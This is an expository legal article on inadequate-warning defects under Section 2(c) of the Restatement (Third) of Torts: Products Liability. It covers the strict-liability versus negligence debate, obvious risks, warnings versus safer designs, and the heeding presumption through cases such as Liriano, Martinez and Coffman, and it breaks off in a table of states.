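# Inadequate product warnings under Section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability

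## What does Section 2(c) require, and is the liability strict or negligent?

Products liability is the part of American tort law that lets people injured by a product sue those who made or sold it. A well-designed and well-built product can still be legally defective because the seller did not tell users about a danger or how to avoid it. Section 2(c) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* sets out when inadequate warnings or instructions make a product defective. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published the Restatement in 1998. The Institute's Restatements summarize rules that state courts have developed case by case, and they do not bind a court until that court adopts them.

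Section 2(c) covers both warnings, which tell users that a risk exists ("this cleaner burns skin"), and instructions, which tell them how to avoid it ("wear rubber gloves"). State courts have described liability in warning cases as both strict liability and negligence, sometimes in the same opinion. Negligence requires proof that the seller failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the seller pay for harm caused by a defective product, even without that proof.

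### From Section 402A to the 1998 text

California's supreme court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963. Two years later, the American Law Institute published Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which made sellers liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, however careful the seller had been. Other states followed, including Minnesota in 1967 (Steenson, 1998, *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*).

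The 1965 text dealt with warnings in comment j, one of the explanatory comments the Institute prints under each rule. Comment j limited the duty to warn to dangers that the seller knew of or should have known of through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight." It also allowed a seller who gave a warning to "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded," and treated a product as not defective if it was safe for those who followed the warning. So the founding text of strict liability already judged warnings by what a seller should have known, which is a negligence idea.

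Section 402A had one definition for every defect. The 1998 Restatement replaces it with three, as the American Law Institute's summary of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* explains. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with a flaw in the glass does. Liability for this kind of defect is strict, so taking all possible care is no defense. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer practicable version, would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and omitting it leaves the product not reasonably safe. Section 2(c) defines the third kind, the warning defect.

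### The elements

Section 2(c) has the same structure as the design rule. The plaintiff must prove that, as of the time of sale, the risk of harm was foreseeable, "reasonable instructions or warnings" could have reduced or avoided it, and their omission left the product "not reasonably safe."

Under the last element, a missing warning makes a product defective only if the product is not reasonably safe without it. This limit matters because almost any label could carry one more useful sentence. Sellers usually don't need to warn about risks that are obvious or generally known. A good warning also does not by itself make up for a bad design.

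Section 2(c) applies to omissions by the seller, another distributor, or "a predecessor in the commercial chain of distribution." A hardware store can therefore be liable for the manufacturer's failure to print an adequate warning on the box.

Comment i directs courts to judge whether a warning is reasonable by its content, how easily people can understand it, how forcefully it is expressed and who the expected users are. It adds that a warning is not inadequate merely because a plaintiff can imagine a better one after an accident.

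The Utah Supreme Court applied these ideas in a case about a fishing boat. Craig Feasel was a passenger when the boat struck something in the water and the impact threw him and the driver overboard. The driver was not wearing the lanyard, a cord that cuts the engine if he leaves the helm. A boat running with nobody aboard tends to turn hard to the right and keep circling, which people in the industry call the "circle of death." The driver swam clear, but the propeller hit Feasel at least three times.

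In *Feasel v. Tracker Marine LLC*, the boat's manual, the engine's manual and a checklist by the throttle all mentioned the lanyard, but no label or manual page warned that the boat might circle if the driver didn't wear it. The trial judge ruled for the manufacturers, and the court of appeals reversed because of that gap. Chief Justice Durrant (2021) took a position between them. Utah already required a warning to catch the user's attention, fairly indicate the specific risks, and be as intense as the size of the risk justifies. Durrant extended the last requirement to specificity: the graver the danger, the more exactly the seller must describe it. The court then sent the case back without deciding whether these warnings were adequate. The engine maker's own product safety manager had testified that an explicit warning about circling would probably lead more drivers to wear the lanyard.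 That testimony is unfavorable to a defendant under the second element of Section 2(c).

Feasel never bought the boat or read its manuals, and the manufacturers argued that warning the buyer was enough. Comment i sets no general rule on whether it is. The test is "reasonableness in the circumstances," which depends on factors such as how grave the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and how feasible and effective a direct warning would be. The Utah court adopted those factors along with Section 2(c) itself. It held that boat makers owe passengers a duty to warn, which they can sometimes meet by warning someone else. Durrant's example of reasonable reliance is a 1990 California case about ski bindings. The manufacturer had taught a rental shop to recognize boots that did not fit its bindings, had no effective way of reaching each skier, and could count on the shop's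 own legal duty to its customers. A friend who owns a bass boat seems less likely than a rental shop to pass on a warning, but that was a question for the trial court.

### Why this is a risk-utility test

A risk-utility test compares the harm that a precaution would prevent with all the burdens of the precaution. Section 2(c) contains no such formula, and Steenson notes that its text does not plainly adopt one, but the words "reasonable" and "not reasonably safe" imply the comparison.

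Maryland's highest court reasoned in 1975 that a warning usually costs no more than some extra printing on a label, so the balance of costs and benefits will almost always favor giving one. Geistfeld (1997), in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, replies that the main burden of a warning is the time and attention it takes from everyone who reads it, rather than the printing.

Geistfeld's model starts from a product with a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $1,000 loss. The expected loss is 1/100 × $1,000, or $10 per product, and a buyer who does not know of the risk overvalues the product by that amount. If half of all buyers are uninformed, Geistfeld treats the average consumer as someone who knows there is a 50% chance that he does not already understand the risk. If learning of the risk is worth the full $10 to an uninformed buyer, disclosure is worth 0.5 × $10, or $5, to the average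 consumer. If only 1% of buyers are uninformed, it is worth 0.01 × $10, or 10 cents.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that reading the extra line costs each buyer 25 cents' worth of attention. The disclosure is then clearly worthwhile in the first case ($5 against 25 cents) and wasteful in the second (10 cents against 25). In general it pays when

share of buyers uninformed × value of the information to them > cost of reading,

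which with these numbers means whenever more than 2.5% of buyers are uninformed.

Extra warnings also make existing ones less effective, because readers skim a long label or stop reading it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of buyers are uninformed and that a new warning is worth 50 cents and costs 25 cents to read, so it is worth adding. But if it also causes one reader in ten to miss another warning worth $5, it costs a further 50 cents and does more harm than good. Geistfeld therefore wants a label to give risks prominence in proportion to their significance, and he considers a badly ordered label inadequate even if it lists every risk.

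The $10 is an upper bound, since some people who learn of a risk will accept it and buy the product anyway. The model also averages across buyers. When 99% of them know of the danger, the remaining 1% still face the full expected loss. Geistfeld answers that they can easily learn of the danger from everyone else. That is plausible for a widely known hazard like a hot stove, but less so for people who are cut off from common knowledge, for instance by language.

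Warnings about quite small risks can pass the test in practice. Geistfeld cites a study of a caustic drain opener in which wearing rubber gloves reduced the chance of a serious hand burn by 6.1 in 100,000. Once informed, 82% of participants said they would wear gloves, although the inconvenience was equivalent to 17 cents a bottle. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior, but the study suggests that many buyers want this sort of information. Geistfeld argues that sellers have little reason to volunteer it, because learning of a risk or a chore makes buyers less willing to buy.

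Scholars disagree about whether juries can do this weighing. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement, had argued earlier that juries find warnings inadequate too readily and so push sellers to overwarn. Geistfeld thinks the problem is that juries are asked one large question. He would break it into smaller ones, such as whether the average consumer would find the risk important in deciding whether to buy, and whether adding a warning about it would significantly weaken the warnings already on the label. These questions do look easier than the engineering disputes that juries already decide in design cases, because jurors have spent their lives as consumers.

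### Risks that nobody could have known

The discussion so far has assumed that the seller could have known of the danger. Whether the liability is fully strict depends on whether the seller must also pay for harm from a danger that no one could have discovered when the product was sold. If the seller does not have to pay for such harm, the liability is at least close to negligence.

In comment m, the Institute limits sellers' liability to risks they knew or should have known about, reasoning that nobody can warn specifically of an unforeseeable risk. The plaintiff must prove that the seller knew or should have known of the risk. The law treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. The issue arises with drugs, medical devices and toxic chemicals, whose effects may take years to appear. It seldom arises with machines, since experts generally know how a press or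 a ladder injures people.

New Jersey took the opposite position in an asbestos case, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* (1982). According to ELR's digest, the court reasoned that fault is irrelevant in strict liability, so it imputed knowledge of the danger to the seller regardless of the state of science at the time. The court thus rejected what lawyers call the "state-of-the-art" defense.

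Two years later the same court, the New Jersey Supreme Court, retreated from that position in *Feldman v. Lederle*. The plaintiff's teeth had become discolored after treatment with a tetracycline antibiotic, and the manufacturer argued that nobody knew of this side effect when it wrote its literature. The court made knowledge, or the ability to know, part of the claim.

Beshada remained good law for asbestos cases. After Feldman, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey still read New Jersey law as denying asbestos manufacturers the state-of-the-art defense against strict liability claims (*In re Asbestos Litigation*, 1986). The state's supreme court restated Beshada's holding in a 2020 opinion. New Jersey thus still imputes knowledge, within limits. An asbestos maker sued there in strict liability cannot escape liability by proving that its product's danger was undiscoverable.

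California faced the same question, also over asbestos. Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, blamed asbestos for his lung disease. By the time of trial he had agreed to proceed on strict liability alone, and he argued that any inquiry into what the manufacturers could have known would turn the case into one about negligence. Justice Panelli (1991), in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*, disagreed. He held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn only of risks that were known or knowable, and that it may offer evidence of the state of science to show that a risk was neither. Otherwise, he wrote, it would become the "virtual insurer" of its product's safe use. The rule is still strict in that it judges a manufacturer by the scientific knowledge available at the time, even if the manufacturer never looked at the research.

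Massachusetts had adopted the hindsight rule, relying partly on New Jersey's decision in *Beshada*, and kept it for fourteen years after New Jersey retreated from it. The Massachusetts court abandoned the rule in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998, available on Justia), a case about silicone breast implants. The manufacturer still lost because the jury had found it negligent. The court reasoned that the law should "induce conduct that is capable of being performed," and no one can warn of an unknowable risk. Sellers in Massachusetts are now liable for failing to warn of risks that were reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or discoverable by reasonable testing, and the court holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in the field. The state's current model jury instruction, *Products Liability Claims* (2025), keeps that rule and compares a warning with the one that "a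 reasonably careful seller" would have given. The instruction uses this negligence language under a third label, breach of an implied warranty (a promise about the product's fitness that the law adds to every sale).

The Massachusetts argument about incentives is persuasive, because holding sellers liable for risks they could not have discovered cannot improve their warnings. But it does not answer the other traditional argument for strict liability, that companies that profit from a product should bear the cost of its injuries because the injured were powerless to protect themselves. A court concerned mainly with compensation could accept Vassallo's reasoning and still follow Beshada, though few have. The notes to the 1998 Restatement listed only four states that imputed knowledge regardless of what the seller could have known: Hawaii, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington. Massachusetts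 abandoned that rule the same year, and the list is too old to establish which rule the other three follow today.

### What the label can change

If courts in nearly every state ask what the seller should have known, the choice between "strict liability" and "negligence" may seem a matter of vocabulary, and the Institute more or less took that view. The drafters left "strict liability" out of the general rule in Section 1 and allowed courts to use either term, or neither, so long as they apply the tests in Section 2. In Utah, for example, Durrant's opinion adopts Section 2(c) and describes manufacturers as "strictly liable" for inadequate warnings, but limits their liability to risks they know or should know of.

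Asking a jury to decide one warning claim under both strict liability and negligence can still produce inconsistent findings. In Minnesota's *Hauenstein v. Loctite Corp.* (1984), which Steenson describes, the jury found that the product was not defective but that the manufacturer had negligently failed to warn. The state's supreme court could not reconcile the two findings. The inconsistency did not affect the result, because the jury also found that the negligence did not cause the injury. For future cases, the court ruled that a plaintiff who alleges only a failure to warn may plead and prove both theories but must choose one by the time the parties finish presenting evidence. The aim of Comment n is also a single instruction for a single warning claim. A plaintiff who challenges both the design and the warning still gets an instruction on each.

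That verdict would be wrong as a matter of law in Massachusetts, where courts hold that a manufacturer cannot be negligent without also breaching the implied warranty. Minnesota's position was less clear. In another 1984 case, its supreme court had identified imputed knowledge as the difference between strict liability and negligence in warning cases. Later opinions applied negligence principles instead, and Steenson concludes that Minnesota courts would not impute knowledge of a danger nobody could have discovered.

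The distinction between strict liability and negligence matters most clearly for shops and distributors. An injured customer suing in negligence has to show that the store itself was careless, while strict liability makes the store liable for the manufacturer's failure to warn adequately. Under the Massachusetts jury instruction, a seller is likewise responsible for a defect that someone else created. A Minnesota statute limits this liability. A store facing a strict liability claim can file an affidavit naming the manufacturer, and the court must dismiss the claim against the store once the manufacturer has been sued and is required to answer. This doesn't apply if the store played a significant part in the design or the warnings, actually knew of the defect, or created it. If the manufacturer later proves unable to pay, the plaintiff can bring the store back into the case.

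## Which risks need no warning, and can a warning excuse an unsafe design?

Under comment j (1998), sellers are generally not liable under Section 2(c) for failing to mention risks, or ways of avoiding risks, that "should be obvious to, or generally known by, foreseeable product users." The words "should be" make the test objective, so one user's ignorance of such a risk does not create a duty to warn.

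The Institute gives two reasons for this rule. A warning that knives cut adds no safety for someone who already knows it, and it may weaken warnings about hidden dangers, which is the crowding effect in Geistfeld's model. Judges often repeat the second argument, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, defend the rule with a review of the research on overwarning but acknowledge that researchers had not yet tested all of the supposed effects.

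Judges often decide for themselves that a danger is obvious. New York judges have held that nobody needs a warning against diving headfirst into a four-foot-deep above-ground pool, and a federal appeals court reached the same conclusion about riding unrestrained in the bed of a pickup truck. If reasonable people could disagree, the jury decides. Bullets are obviously dangerous, but in *House v. Armour* (1996), Utah's supreme court found a genuine dispute over whether users of a protective vest would realize that some high-velocity ammunition could pierce it.

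Courts used to take more of these questions away from juries. In 1898 Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on Massachusetts's highest court, ruled against a pedestrian who had fallen into a coal hole beside a Boston street, reasoning that a heap of coal on the sidewalk was warning enough. Justice Knowlton, dissenting, pointed out that it was dark, the street was crowded, and the woman had just come from Spain and had never seen coal delivered through a hole. The Second Circuit retold the story in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999) and observed that courts have since largely sided with Knowlton.

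### The missing guard

*Liriano* is a hard test of the rule, because almost everyone knows what a meat grinder does. Luis Liriano was seventeen, had recently immigrated to the United States, and had worked at a grocery store for one week. Nobody had taught him to use the grinder. Judge Calabresi recounted, when the case first reached the court, that the "worm," the part that grinds the meat, caught Liriano's right hand, and he lost the hand and his lower forearm. Hobart had sold the machine with a guard whose holes let meat through but kept hands out. The store had removed the guard, and the machine had no warning against using it without one.

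Liriano could not win a design-defect claim because the store had substantially modified the machine after the sale. New York's highest court held that a failure-to-warn claim could proceed despite such a modification. It left the question of whether the danger was too obvious to require a warning in this case to the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York.

The Second Circuit avoided that question by reasoning that a warning can also tell people about a safer alternative. In its example, a sign reading "Danger–Steep Grade" is useless to a driver who can see the mountain, but a sign that also points to a flatter detour is still useful, since the driver may have thought there was no other way through. Similarly, a worker can know that an open grinder may take off his hand and still not know that the manufacturer supplies a guard, or that he can ask for it. The court held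 that a jury could find the warning reasonable if enough workers didn't know this and the cost of telling them was low enough.

This is easier to reconcile with 1998 comment j than it first appears. The comment excuses a seller from telling users how to avoid a risk only if the way to avoid it should also be obvious or generally known, and a worker can't see a guard that someone has removed. The analogy is weaker on what the worker can do with the information. Judge Newman, who concurred with considerable doubt, noted that a driver can take the detour, while a supermarket employee may have no guarded machine to ask for.

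Hobart also argued that Liriano had offered no evidence that a label would have changed anything. The court held that he could get to a jury without it. When conduct is negligent precisely because it tends to cause a certain kind of injury, and that injury follows, jurors may infer that the conduct caused it unless the defendant produces evidence against that inference. The judges took this reasoning from a 1920 New York case about a buggy that collided with a car while traveling after dark without lights. The inference resembles the heeding presumption, under which courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning. It seems weaker for a missing label than for missing lights, because a label helps only those who understand it, and Liriano could not read English. A picture might have warned him, but the ruling did not require him to prove that.

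Bowbeer was in-house counsel at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran was a partner in a California law firm. They object that the decision sets no limit on the duty to warn. If a manufacturer must warn workers about a missing guard, they ask, must it also warn them about a guard with enlarged holes, or a grounded plug that someone has replaced with an ungrounded one? They argue that a supermarket worker would meet similar labels on the forklift, the trash compactor and the delivery van, and would soon stop reading them. They also complain that the judges relied on intuition in assuming the label would work. In one experiment they cite, laypeople compared two drain-cleaner labels that researchers had already tested on college students. Fewer than half of the engineering students, a third of the law students and 17% of the shoppers picked the label that had worked better. That result casts doubt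 on Geistfeld's view that jurors' experience as consumers equips them to judge warnings.

The court's use of its main source is also open to criticism. The court built its argument on an article by Henderson and Twerski. Henderson, the Restatement's co-drafter, represented Hobart, according to the Second Circuit's list of counsel. Bowbeer and Killoran point out that the passage it relied on concerned hidden risks that users cannot reduce, such as a drug's side effects, where a warning lets people decide whether to take the product at all.

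Their prediction of endless labels is exaggerated. Hobart began putting a warning about the guard on new grinders in 1962, and it did not have to list every removable part. Their point about timing is stronger. Hobart had sold this grinder by 1961 with the guard riveted on, and they found nothing in the opinion or the briefs to suggest that it could have foreseen then that owners would remove the guards. If the duty arose only when Hobart learned of the practice, the company would have had to trace a machine that had since changed hands. The Restatement imposes such a post-sale duty only in limited circumstances.

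The jury assigned only 5% of the defendants' liability to Hobart and 95% to the store, and a second jury held Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury. Claims involving missing guards can also fail before trial. In 2024 the same court upheld the dismissal of a warning claim by a butcher's apprentice who lost an arm after co-workers removed a grinder's guard to speed up the work, according to Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case*.

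### Why obviousness does not excuse the design

If Hobart had sold the grinder with no guard, the obvious danger would not by itself have defeated a design claim. Under New Mexico's jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Obvious or known danger; design and safety device*, a supplier has no duty to warn of an obvious risk. But the supplier must still use ordinary care to design the risk away, or add a safety device, if it could reasonably expect users to fail to protect themselves or others "despite awareness of the danger."

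A warning gives people information, so it adds nothing when the danger is already obvious. A guard still protects a worker who knows the danger but is tired, hurrying or distracted. Twerski and Henderson (2015) likewise say in *Fixing Failure to Warn* that obviousness defeats a warning claim but is no defense to a design claim if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the danger. Minnesota's supreme court adopted this view in 1982, when it overruled a six-year-old decision that had let obviousness bar recovery. Steenson reports that obviousness is now one factor among many in design cases there.

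### When the seller did warn

Users can get hurt even when a printed warning or the obviousness of a danger has informed them of the risk. Yet some courts read 1965 comment j as letting a manufacturer print a label instead of adding a cheap guard. Owen (2004), in *The Puzzle of Comment j*, argues that those courts misread the comment, which he says applies only to products whose dangers nobody can design away, notably food, alcohol, tobacco and prescription drugs.

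The 1998 drafters went further and rejected it as "unfortunate language." Under comment l, which replaced it, a seller that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must generally do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of the risk. The drafters reasoned that a warning may not reach users, users may be inattentive, and some will not be motivated to comply.

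The drafters illustrate the rule with a worker named Jeremy, who rides on a garbage truck. Large red letters on the back of the truck warn workers to keep their hands and feet away. Jeremy loses his balance while jumping onto the rear step as the truck moves between stops, and the compaction blade severs his foot. He did not ignore the warning, and it could not have kept him from losing his balance, so he can still try to prove that the truck needed a safety guard. The drafters adapted the example from a 1978 Massachusetts case.

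Jeremy is a sympathetic plaintiff because he slipped, whereas the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) applied comment l to a man who had disregarded a clear warning. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch truck tire on a 16.5-inch rim. A 16-inch tire will slip over a rim of that size but cannot seat against it, and inflating it can break the bead, the steel-wired edge that holds the tire in place. A red and yellow label on the tire showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air, with instructions never to mount a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, inflate a tire lying on the floor, or lean over it during inflation. Martinez was leaning over the tire when it exploded and injured him. He had thought the rim was the right size because a 16-inch tire had just come off it, and his employer had not given him a working tire-mounting machine.

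Martinez argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead; he did not criticize the label. The bead in his tire had layers of thin parallel wires joined at a splice, which tended to break. Competitors were already using a thicker single wire, wound by computer, which eliminated that weak point. Goodrich's own expert testified that in a mismatched tire the old bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the single-strand bead would hold until at least 130. Firestone had described the problem with the splice in a patent application in 1955. Goodyear had adopted the stronger bead in some of its light-truck tires in 1977, and General Tire used it from 1982 in the same kind of tire that injured Martinez. Goodrich introduced the stronger bead in another line in 1991, a year after making Martinez's tire.

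The jury awarded the Martinez family $5.5 million in actual damages and $11.5 million in punitive damages. A settlement with the companies behind the rim and a pretrial agreement limiting the punitive damages reduced the judgment to about $10.3 million, including interest. The court of appeals reversed the punitive award because it found no evidence of gross negligence. Goodrich appealed the rest, arguing under 1965 comment j that a tire with a clear and adequate warning could not be defective. It lost five to four. The majority held that a warning is one factor for the jury to weigh in deciding whether a design is reasonably safe, and said that people commonly fail to follow even basic instructions.

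Justice Hecht's dissent agreed that 1965 comment j was wrong and accepted comment l, but argued that Goodrich had satisfied it. The label had reached Martinez, who admitted that he knew better than to lean over a tire while inflating it. Obeying the label would have prevented the injury, whereas a stronger bead would only have raised the pressure at which a mismatched tire explodes. The record showed just one other claimed injury involving a tire with this kind of label, although Goodrich had made thousands of such tires. Hecht compared the tire to an aerosol can, which a manufacturer need not redesign to survive a fire if it warns people not to burn it. He also thought it unfair for careful buyers to pay higher prices to cover the injuries of careless ones.

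The accident figures are the best part of this argument, and the majority conceded that they might persuade many juries. But two claims among "thousands" of tires is not clearly a negligible rate when the injury can be fatal, and a Goodrich representative admitted that the stronger bead would have prevented this accident. Hecht also assumes perfect obedience to the label, but he judges the bead by what happens if a mechanic keeps adding air to a tire that will not seat. His comparison would look different if he judged both precautions by how people actually behave in a tire shop.

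Hecht also worried that once a plaintiff had identified a safer design, no manufacturer could now win without a jury. A year later, however, the same court held that a judge may decide the question if "reasonable minds cannot differ" about the balance of risk and utility. A later Texas opinion on Justia quotes the passage.

### The limits of attention

The drafters' notes to comment l cite a 1994 article by the law professor Howard Latin, *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations*. Hanson and Kysar (1999) describe his argument in detail. Latin thought the 1965 comment j assumed a "Rational Risk Calculator," a consumer who reads each warning, weighs the risk and acts accordingly. He proposed replacing this model with one of "Mistake and Momentary Inattention."

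Some people cannot read warnings, and others encounter too many to read them all. People who do read a warning rarely reread it before each use, and some accidents result from reflexes, before the user could recall the warning. Because most uses of a dangerous product end safely, people familiar with it treat their own good record as evidence that it is safe. They also tend to think they are more careful than others. Latin concluded that consumers underestimate most product risks most of the time, and that a good warning should supplement a reasonably safe design, never replace it.

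The economist W. Kip Viscusi accepted most of these limitations but not the conclusion. He argued that a warning that fails to inform people is a bad warning, and that the remedy is a better one with standardized wording. He cited evidence that people overestimate small risks, and he valued warnings because they leave consumers free to choose. But in an experiment he reported on household bleach, only 23% of people who saw the leading brand's label knew not to mix bleach with toilet bowl cleaner, compared with 16% of those who saw no warning.

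Hanson and Kysar think the psychological research largely leaves open whether consumers underestimate or overestimate product risks. That dispute matters less for comment l than it seems to, because Jeremy could have overestimated the danger of the compaction blade and still have slipped. The argument for a guard is that people's attention lapses, which Viscusi's evidence about risk estimates does not address. His argument is stronger where people choose deliberately, such as when they decide whether to buy a product.

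Under Comment l, if no reasonable alternative design would avoid a risk, adequate instructions and warnings are normally enough to make the product reasonably safe. Warnings also count when a jury compares two possible designs. In a 1997 California case about a household cleaner containing hydrofluoric acid, which Hecht quoted, the court let jurors consider the warnings on the bottle in deciding whether the design was too dangerous. The court reasoned that a power saw judged without its directions would seem too dangerous to sell.

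## How does a plaintiff prove that a better warning would have prevented the harm?

A plaintiff who proves that a seller should have given a better warning must still prove that the warning would have prevented the harm. Lawyers distinguish general causation from specific causation. General causation is whether the product can cause this kind of harm. Specific causation, in a warning case, is whether the injured person would have read an adequate warning, acted on it and escaped the injury.

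General causation is whether a product can cause the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered, such as whether a meat grinder can injure a hand. Twerski and Henderson observe that it is seldom in dispute except in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. In one chemical case, *James v. Bessemer Processing Co. Inc* (1998), Walter James had worked for 26 years at a New Jersey plant that cleaned used oil and chemical drums, and he died of stomach and liver cancer at 52. The New Jersey Supreme Court was willing to presume that he or his employer would have followed a warning about the residues, but not that the residues caused his cancer. His widow had to show that he was in frequent, regular and close contact with a defendant's products, and to offer scientific evidence linking that exposure to his illness.

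Specific causation is hard to prove in a different way, because it depends on what would have happened if the warning had been better. If the user is dead, there may be nobody who can say whether he looked at the label.

### Turning comment j around

W. T. Jacobs, a Texas barber, bought two cans of freon in 1966 to recharge his car's air conditioner. A can connected to the low-pressure side of the compressor empties into the system. Jacobs connected his to the high-pressure side, which forced pressure into the can until it burst and injured his hand. The label gave general instructions for connecting the can, but its only warning was against letting the can get too hot.

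The jury in *Technical Chemical Company v. Jacobs* (1972) found that the missing warning had exposed Jacobs to an unreasonable risk, but refused to find that it had caused his injury. An intermediate court considered that refusal irrelevant and awarded him $24,000. Justice Pope, writing for the Supreme Court of Texas, disagreed. He reasoned that because the defect was in the label rather than the can, Jacobs had to show that the label contributed to the accident.

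Pope recognized how difficult this can be to prove, and he relied on 1965 comment j, which lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it. He reasoned that when a seller doesn't warn, the user should get the benefit of the same assumption, which is called the heeding presumption. A manufacturer can rebut it with evidence that the user was blind, illiterate, drunk or careless, or would have misused the product anyway.

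Jacobs's own case was well suited to rebuttal. He first testified that the can exploded while he stood under a shade tree preparing to read the directions. Witnesses and the markings on the can showed that he had already connected it, and he abandoned that story. That left his own statements that he had not read the label before the explosion. The court held that jurors could have concluded that he would have disregarded any warning. It still sent the case back to the trial court because the intermediate court had also held that the jury's finding on causation went against the great weight of the evidence.

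Pope's inference is weaker than it looks because the comment concerned what a seller may assume, not how users behave. Bexis, a contributor to the defense-side Drug and Device Law blog, complained in a 2014 survey that the comment's drafters never contemplated this use. He also argues that states adopting the 1998 Restatement should drop the presumption because the 1998 drafters rejected the comment's language. That would follow only in states where the presumption has no other support. The 1998 text leaves causation to each state's ordinary rules.

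States also differ in which burden the presumption shifts to the manufacturer. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence on a point or lose it, and a party with the burden of persuasion must convince the jury. In Arizona, Bexis reports, the judge decides whether the manufacturer has offered enough contrary evidence. If it has, the presumption disappears and the jury never hears of it. Someone in Jacobs's position would then have to prove that he would have read a better label. New Jersey's rule is less clear, because the court clerk's summary of *James* requires a defendant to "produce evidence" that the worker would have ignored a warning, but in the next paragraph puts "the burden of proof" on defendants.

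Indiana's supreme court held in 2009 that the presumption, even if unrebutted, establishes only that the user would have read and obeyed the warning. The plaintiff must still show that his injury came from the danger that an adequate warning would have prevented.

### Why New Jersey accepts the presumption and Nevada rejects it

George Coffman worked as an electrician in cramped ship interiors at the Philadelphia naval shipyard from 1951 to 1969, usually within a few feet of people installing asbestos insulation. None of the asbestos products that Keene Corporation supplied carried a health warning. When Coffman developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, Keene argued that there was no evidence he would have followed a warning. The trial judge told the jury to presume that he would have. The jury awarded him $406,000 and found Keene about 15% responsible, and the New Jersey Supreme Court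 upheld the verdict in *Coffman v. Keene Corp* (1993).

Justice Handler, whom the blog post *The Anniversary of New Jersey's Adoption of the "Heeding Presumption"* (2021) quotes, conceded that the heeding presumption "is not firmly based on empirical evidence" and is not a logical inference either. He adopted it as a matter of policy, to give manufacturers a strong incentive to warn and to make it easier for victims to obtain redress. For products used at work, he allowed manufacturers to rebut it by proving either that the worker, given a meaningful choice, would have ignored the warning, or that the employer would have ignored it and kept workers from protecting themselves.

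Evidence of habit can help a manufacturer too. According to LexPlug's summary of *Graves v. Church & Dwight Co., Inc*, a New Jersey appeals court decided later in 1993 that a plaintiff's long familiarity with a product and his history of ignoring other health warnings could make causation a question for the jury. The plaintiff, William Graves, had taken baking soda for indigestion since childhood.

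In *Thomasenia L. Fowler v. Akzo Nobel Chemicals, Inc* (2022), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an asbestos company cannot make up for an inadequate warning on its bags by sending adequate information to a worker's employer. Willis Edenfield handled asbestos for some forty years at an adhesives plant and died of mesothelioma, a cancer. Union Carbide's bags warned of "serious bodily harm" but did not mention cancer. The company had also sent safety information to his employers, who did not pass it on. Justice Albin reasoned that a properly warned worker can take precautions or leave the job. Some workers are more able to do this than others, but a warning on the bag at least reaches those whose employers do not pass on safety information.

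Nevada's supreme court, by contrast, rejected the heeding presumption in *Rivera v. Philip Morris, Incorporated* (2009). Pamela Rivera began smoking in 1969, when cigarette packs carried only a general health warning, and continued until she died of brain cancer in 1999. Her family alleged that lung cancer had caused the brain cancer. A federal judge applied the presumption, then asked the Nevada court whether state law recognized it.

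Justice Saitta answered that it does not. Nevada plaintiffs must produce evidence on every element of their claim, and she would not shift that burden to the manufacturer, even temporarily. She also gave two policy reasons. Nevada wants manufacturers to make safe products whatever their labels say, so its courts should not encourage reliance on warnings. And it is illogical to presume that people heed warnings, which, in the words of a Montana decision she quoted, "often go unread or, where read, ignored."

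Saitta's argument about reliance on warnings does not fit the heeding presumption well. She took it from comment l, which prevents sellers from using a warning to excuse a bad design, but the presumption makes sellers pay for bad warnings and doesn't excuse any design. Her argument about behavior is better, but Handler had already conceded most of it. The main disagreement between the two courts is whether a judge may presume something doubtful to give manufacturers a reason to warn.

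Rivera's family might have struggled even with the presumption, because cigarette packs warned of lung cancer from 1985 onward and she smoked for another fourteen years. The family's best reply would be that cigarettes are addictive, so a frank warning in 1969 could have stopped her from starting, but by 1985 it was too late for one to make her quit.

### How often people heed warnings

A warning helps only someone who notices it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment and acts on it. Evidence about one step can be misleading about the others. In the drain-opener study that Geistfeld cites, 82% of participants said they would wear gloves, but they had already read the label and were only stating an intention.

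Viscusi's experiment on household bleach suggests how large that problem can be. The leading brand's label informed only about seven people in a hundred who would not otherwise have known of the danger. If 82% of those seven took the precaution, the label would protect about six (0.07 × 0.82 ≈ 0.06). This estimate is crude because it combines figures from two different products, but six in a hundred is far below the better-than-even chance that a plaintiff ordinarily has to prove.

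But the presumption applies to an adequate warning, and the bleach label may not have been one. Utah, for instance, requires a warning to catch the user's attention. A notice that most people overlook could fail that test, so the presumption is less unrealistic than the bleach figures suggest. That requirement also makes the reasoning slightly circular, because jurors who reject a label on the ground that nobody would notice it have nearly decided that people would notice an adequate one.

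### Which states use it

According to an unsigned survey on the legal publishing site JD Supra, sixteen states expressly recognize the presumption, some only in limited circumstances. The other states have either rejected it or not settled the matter. The survey also covers the District of Columbia. Its newest case dates from March 2018, so the count is at least several years out of date.

| Position in the JD Supra survey | Examples |
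|---|---|
| Recognizes the presumption | Arizona, Kansas, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Missouri, New Jersey, Ohio, Utah |
| Recognizes it with limits | Pennsylvania, Texas |
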